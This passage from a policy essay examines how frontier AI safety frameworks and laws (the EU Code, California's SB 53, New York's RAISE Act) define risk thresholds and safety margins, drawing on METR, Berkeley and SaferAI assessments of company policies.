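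METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to comply with the Code, though METR does not recommend it as good practice. It shows how little a policy needs to contain, since its clause on safety margins lists the Code's three uncertainties in nearly the same words and gives no figure for the margin. Signatories may have given the AI Office more detail in their reports, but these are confidential, so outsiders cannot check.

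### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk by outcome, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, set the thresholds at 100 people and the same dollar amount. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

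These figures set how severe a harm must be but not how likely, so they are only half of a risk threshold. They also don't specify which capabilities would let a model cause such harm. SB 53 leaves that to large developers, who must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The law doesn't require these thresholds to be measurable or to include a safety margin.

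A company may also define severe harm far less strictly than the law does. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a threshold based on it could miss a model that might help someone kill 60 people.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company promises to act when a model scores 50 percent on a named test, anyone with the result can see whether it kept its promise. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to act when a model gives attackers "meaningful" help.

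Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Stelling and colleagues judged its compliance document less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. Anthropic had endorsed the law, partly because it preserved developers' flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

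In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check what they disclose. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also says California has yet to decide how detailed company frameworks should be. That decision largely determines whether anyone can check a safety margin, because officials can only verify a margin if the company has stated it.

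### Halfway to expert level

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the few proposals to suggest how large the safety margin should be. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to keep models well below the level of human experts, for example by setting the threshold halfway to that level. Their advice is meant especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw such a model or stop users from removing its safeguards. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards entirely, since people could easily get around nearly all of those available at the time.

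"Halfway" is clear only on a scale with agreed units and starting point. METR's time horizon at least has units. Suppose that expert level means completing tasks that take a person eight hours, and that models' time horizons double every 89 days, as METR estimated in January 2026. The table shows three ways to find the halfway point.

| Meaning of "halfway" | Threshold | Warning before models reach eight hours |
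|---|---|---|
| Half the hours | 4 hours | 3 months |
| Half the doublings, starting from one minute | 22 minutes | 13 months |
| Half the doublings, starting from one second | 3 minutes | 22 months |

All three readings are reasonable, yet the longest warning is about seven times as long as the shortest. Counting in doublings suits a quantity that grows exponentially, but the result then depends on the scale's starting point, and there is no natural choice for it.

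On the virology troubleshooting test described earlier, a threshold halfway between zero and the expert score would also have given a very early alarm, and quite possibly a false one. Experts score a little over 20 percent, so the threshold would have been about 11 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts before the laboratory trial of mid-2025, which found no clear benefit to novices even from newer models.

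Raman and colleagues also suggest setting the limit at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes severe. They define "substantial" as greater than detectable, but what is detectable depends on the study. The laboratory trial, for instance, could easily have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. A limit defined this way becomes looser as tests get worse, whereas the wildlife and fishery rules become stricter because they calculate the buffer from measurement error.

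Another of their suggestions works more like those rules. Developers can compare a threshold with either the average uplift measured in a trial or the upper end of its confidence interval. In Anthropic's uplift trial, Claude Opus 4 would have passed on the average, but it would have failed on the upper end even under the most favourable reading of the published errors.

The Berkeley group recommends a larger study if the interval crosses the threshold. With the same scores and favourable reading, Anthropic would have needed nearly 120 people in each group, instead of 8 to 10, to bring the upper end below its cut-off of 2.8. Using the upper end gives a margin of definite size, which a developer can reduce by collecting better evidence. But this margin covers only random error. If weak elicitation made the model look less useful than it was, the whole interval would be too low.

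### What outside assessors found

Researchers were criticising the basis of company thresholds before either law took effect. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, September 2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the policy used test results and other evidence to estimate it and assign the model a safety level. Such an instrument should be valid, meaning its levels reflect the real risk, and reliable, meaning different assessors would assign the same level.

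Two of the six problems Kasirzadeh identified concerned what counted as a catastrophe. Anthropic considered only harm that a single model caused directly, which left out models that are dangerous only in combination and indirect effects such as an arms race. Kasirzadeh also pointed out that the higher safety levels had no definitions yet, that testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour cannot cover every possible use, and that nobody held developers responsible for classifying a dangerous model as safe.

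Anthropic had also not rigorously justified defining a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company could argue for a higher figure to avoid stricter rules. The same question applies to the figure of 50 people in California's law, although a legislature chose that number. Kasirzadeh recommended a larger safety buffer for the higher levels but did not suggest a size. The following month, Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer.

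The most detailed grading of company policies came from SaferAI in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 policies from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups, one of which covered how companies analyse risk and set thresholds. The table gives results for five of the companies.

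| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 39% |

The lowest scores in the second column were for risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. No company expressed its tolerance as a probability of a given harm. Without such a probability, a company cannot show that a threshold and its safeguards keep the risk acceptable, which Measure 4.1 asks signatories to justify.

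Companies scored somewhat better for thresholds described in words, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta at 50 percent. But 8 of the 12 scored 10 percent or less for numerical thresholds, and none scored above 10 percent for measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak rate. So the companies had set almost no numbers for the third part of the Code's margin.

The scores measure what companies wrote in their policies, not how safe their models are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well with a threshold set far too high, and that scoring involves judgement. SaferAI had also helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic received full marks for rules that fixed how often it tests its models, but it dropped those rules in February 2026.

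The grading also showed that xAI's final policy of August 2025 omitted the numerical capability thresholds that had been in its draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks.

### Whether the law should set a number

The Code became less numerical during drafting. Its third draft, in March 2025, removed key performance indicators to give developers more room in how they met its aims, according to LexisNexis (2025). Supporters of flexible rules argue that AI changes too fast for fixed ones. Anthropic backed the Code while calling for "private sector agility". As a regulated company, it has an interest in flexible rules, but that does not make the argument wrong.

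The AI Act's compute threshold shows how a number can go out of date. The chairs of the drafting group thought 10²⁵ operations might have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it. By July 2025, they were citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, many of them far less capable than the leading models.

METR's template is a similar cautionary example. In August 2025, it set the tier for automated AI research at projects that take an expert at least eight hours. By November, METR had raised this to 40 hours and called for stronger security at that tier. At the doubling rate used above, models progress from eight-hour to 40-hour projects in about seven months. A law that fixed the threshold at eight hours would soon have needed amending, but it would also have stopped anyone from moving the threshold as models approached it.

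A number in law can also look more precise than the science supports. Requiring a sixfold buffer, for example, would not make the buffer any easier to measure. A single figure could not suit both a biology trial that measures uplift and a cyber test that counts completed attacks.

These are good reasons not to write one margin into law for every model and risk, but they don't justify letting a developer leave its margin undefined. Raman and colleagues argue that a threshold should be specific enough that assessors with the same resources would reach the same conclusion about a model. The word "appropriate" is not that specific. If a company calls its margin appropriate and then releases a model that turns out to be past the limit, nobody can tell whether the margin was too small or the company ignored it.

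The law could instead require each developer to choose a figure, state its units, explain how it reached that figure and report how accurate its earlier forecasts were. The figure can change with the technology, and a regulator can still compare it with what happened. Fisheries law works roughly this way, with regional councils choosing the acceptable risk of overfishing.

The EU may not need new legislation to require a quantified safety margin. Under the Code, developers are already expected to give details of the margin, which should reflect the accuracy of past assessments. The Code's chairs also urged the AI Office to issue guidance on how to comply. The office could interpret "details" to mean a number and the method used to derive it, and ask developers to compare each new report with the previous one.
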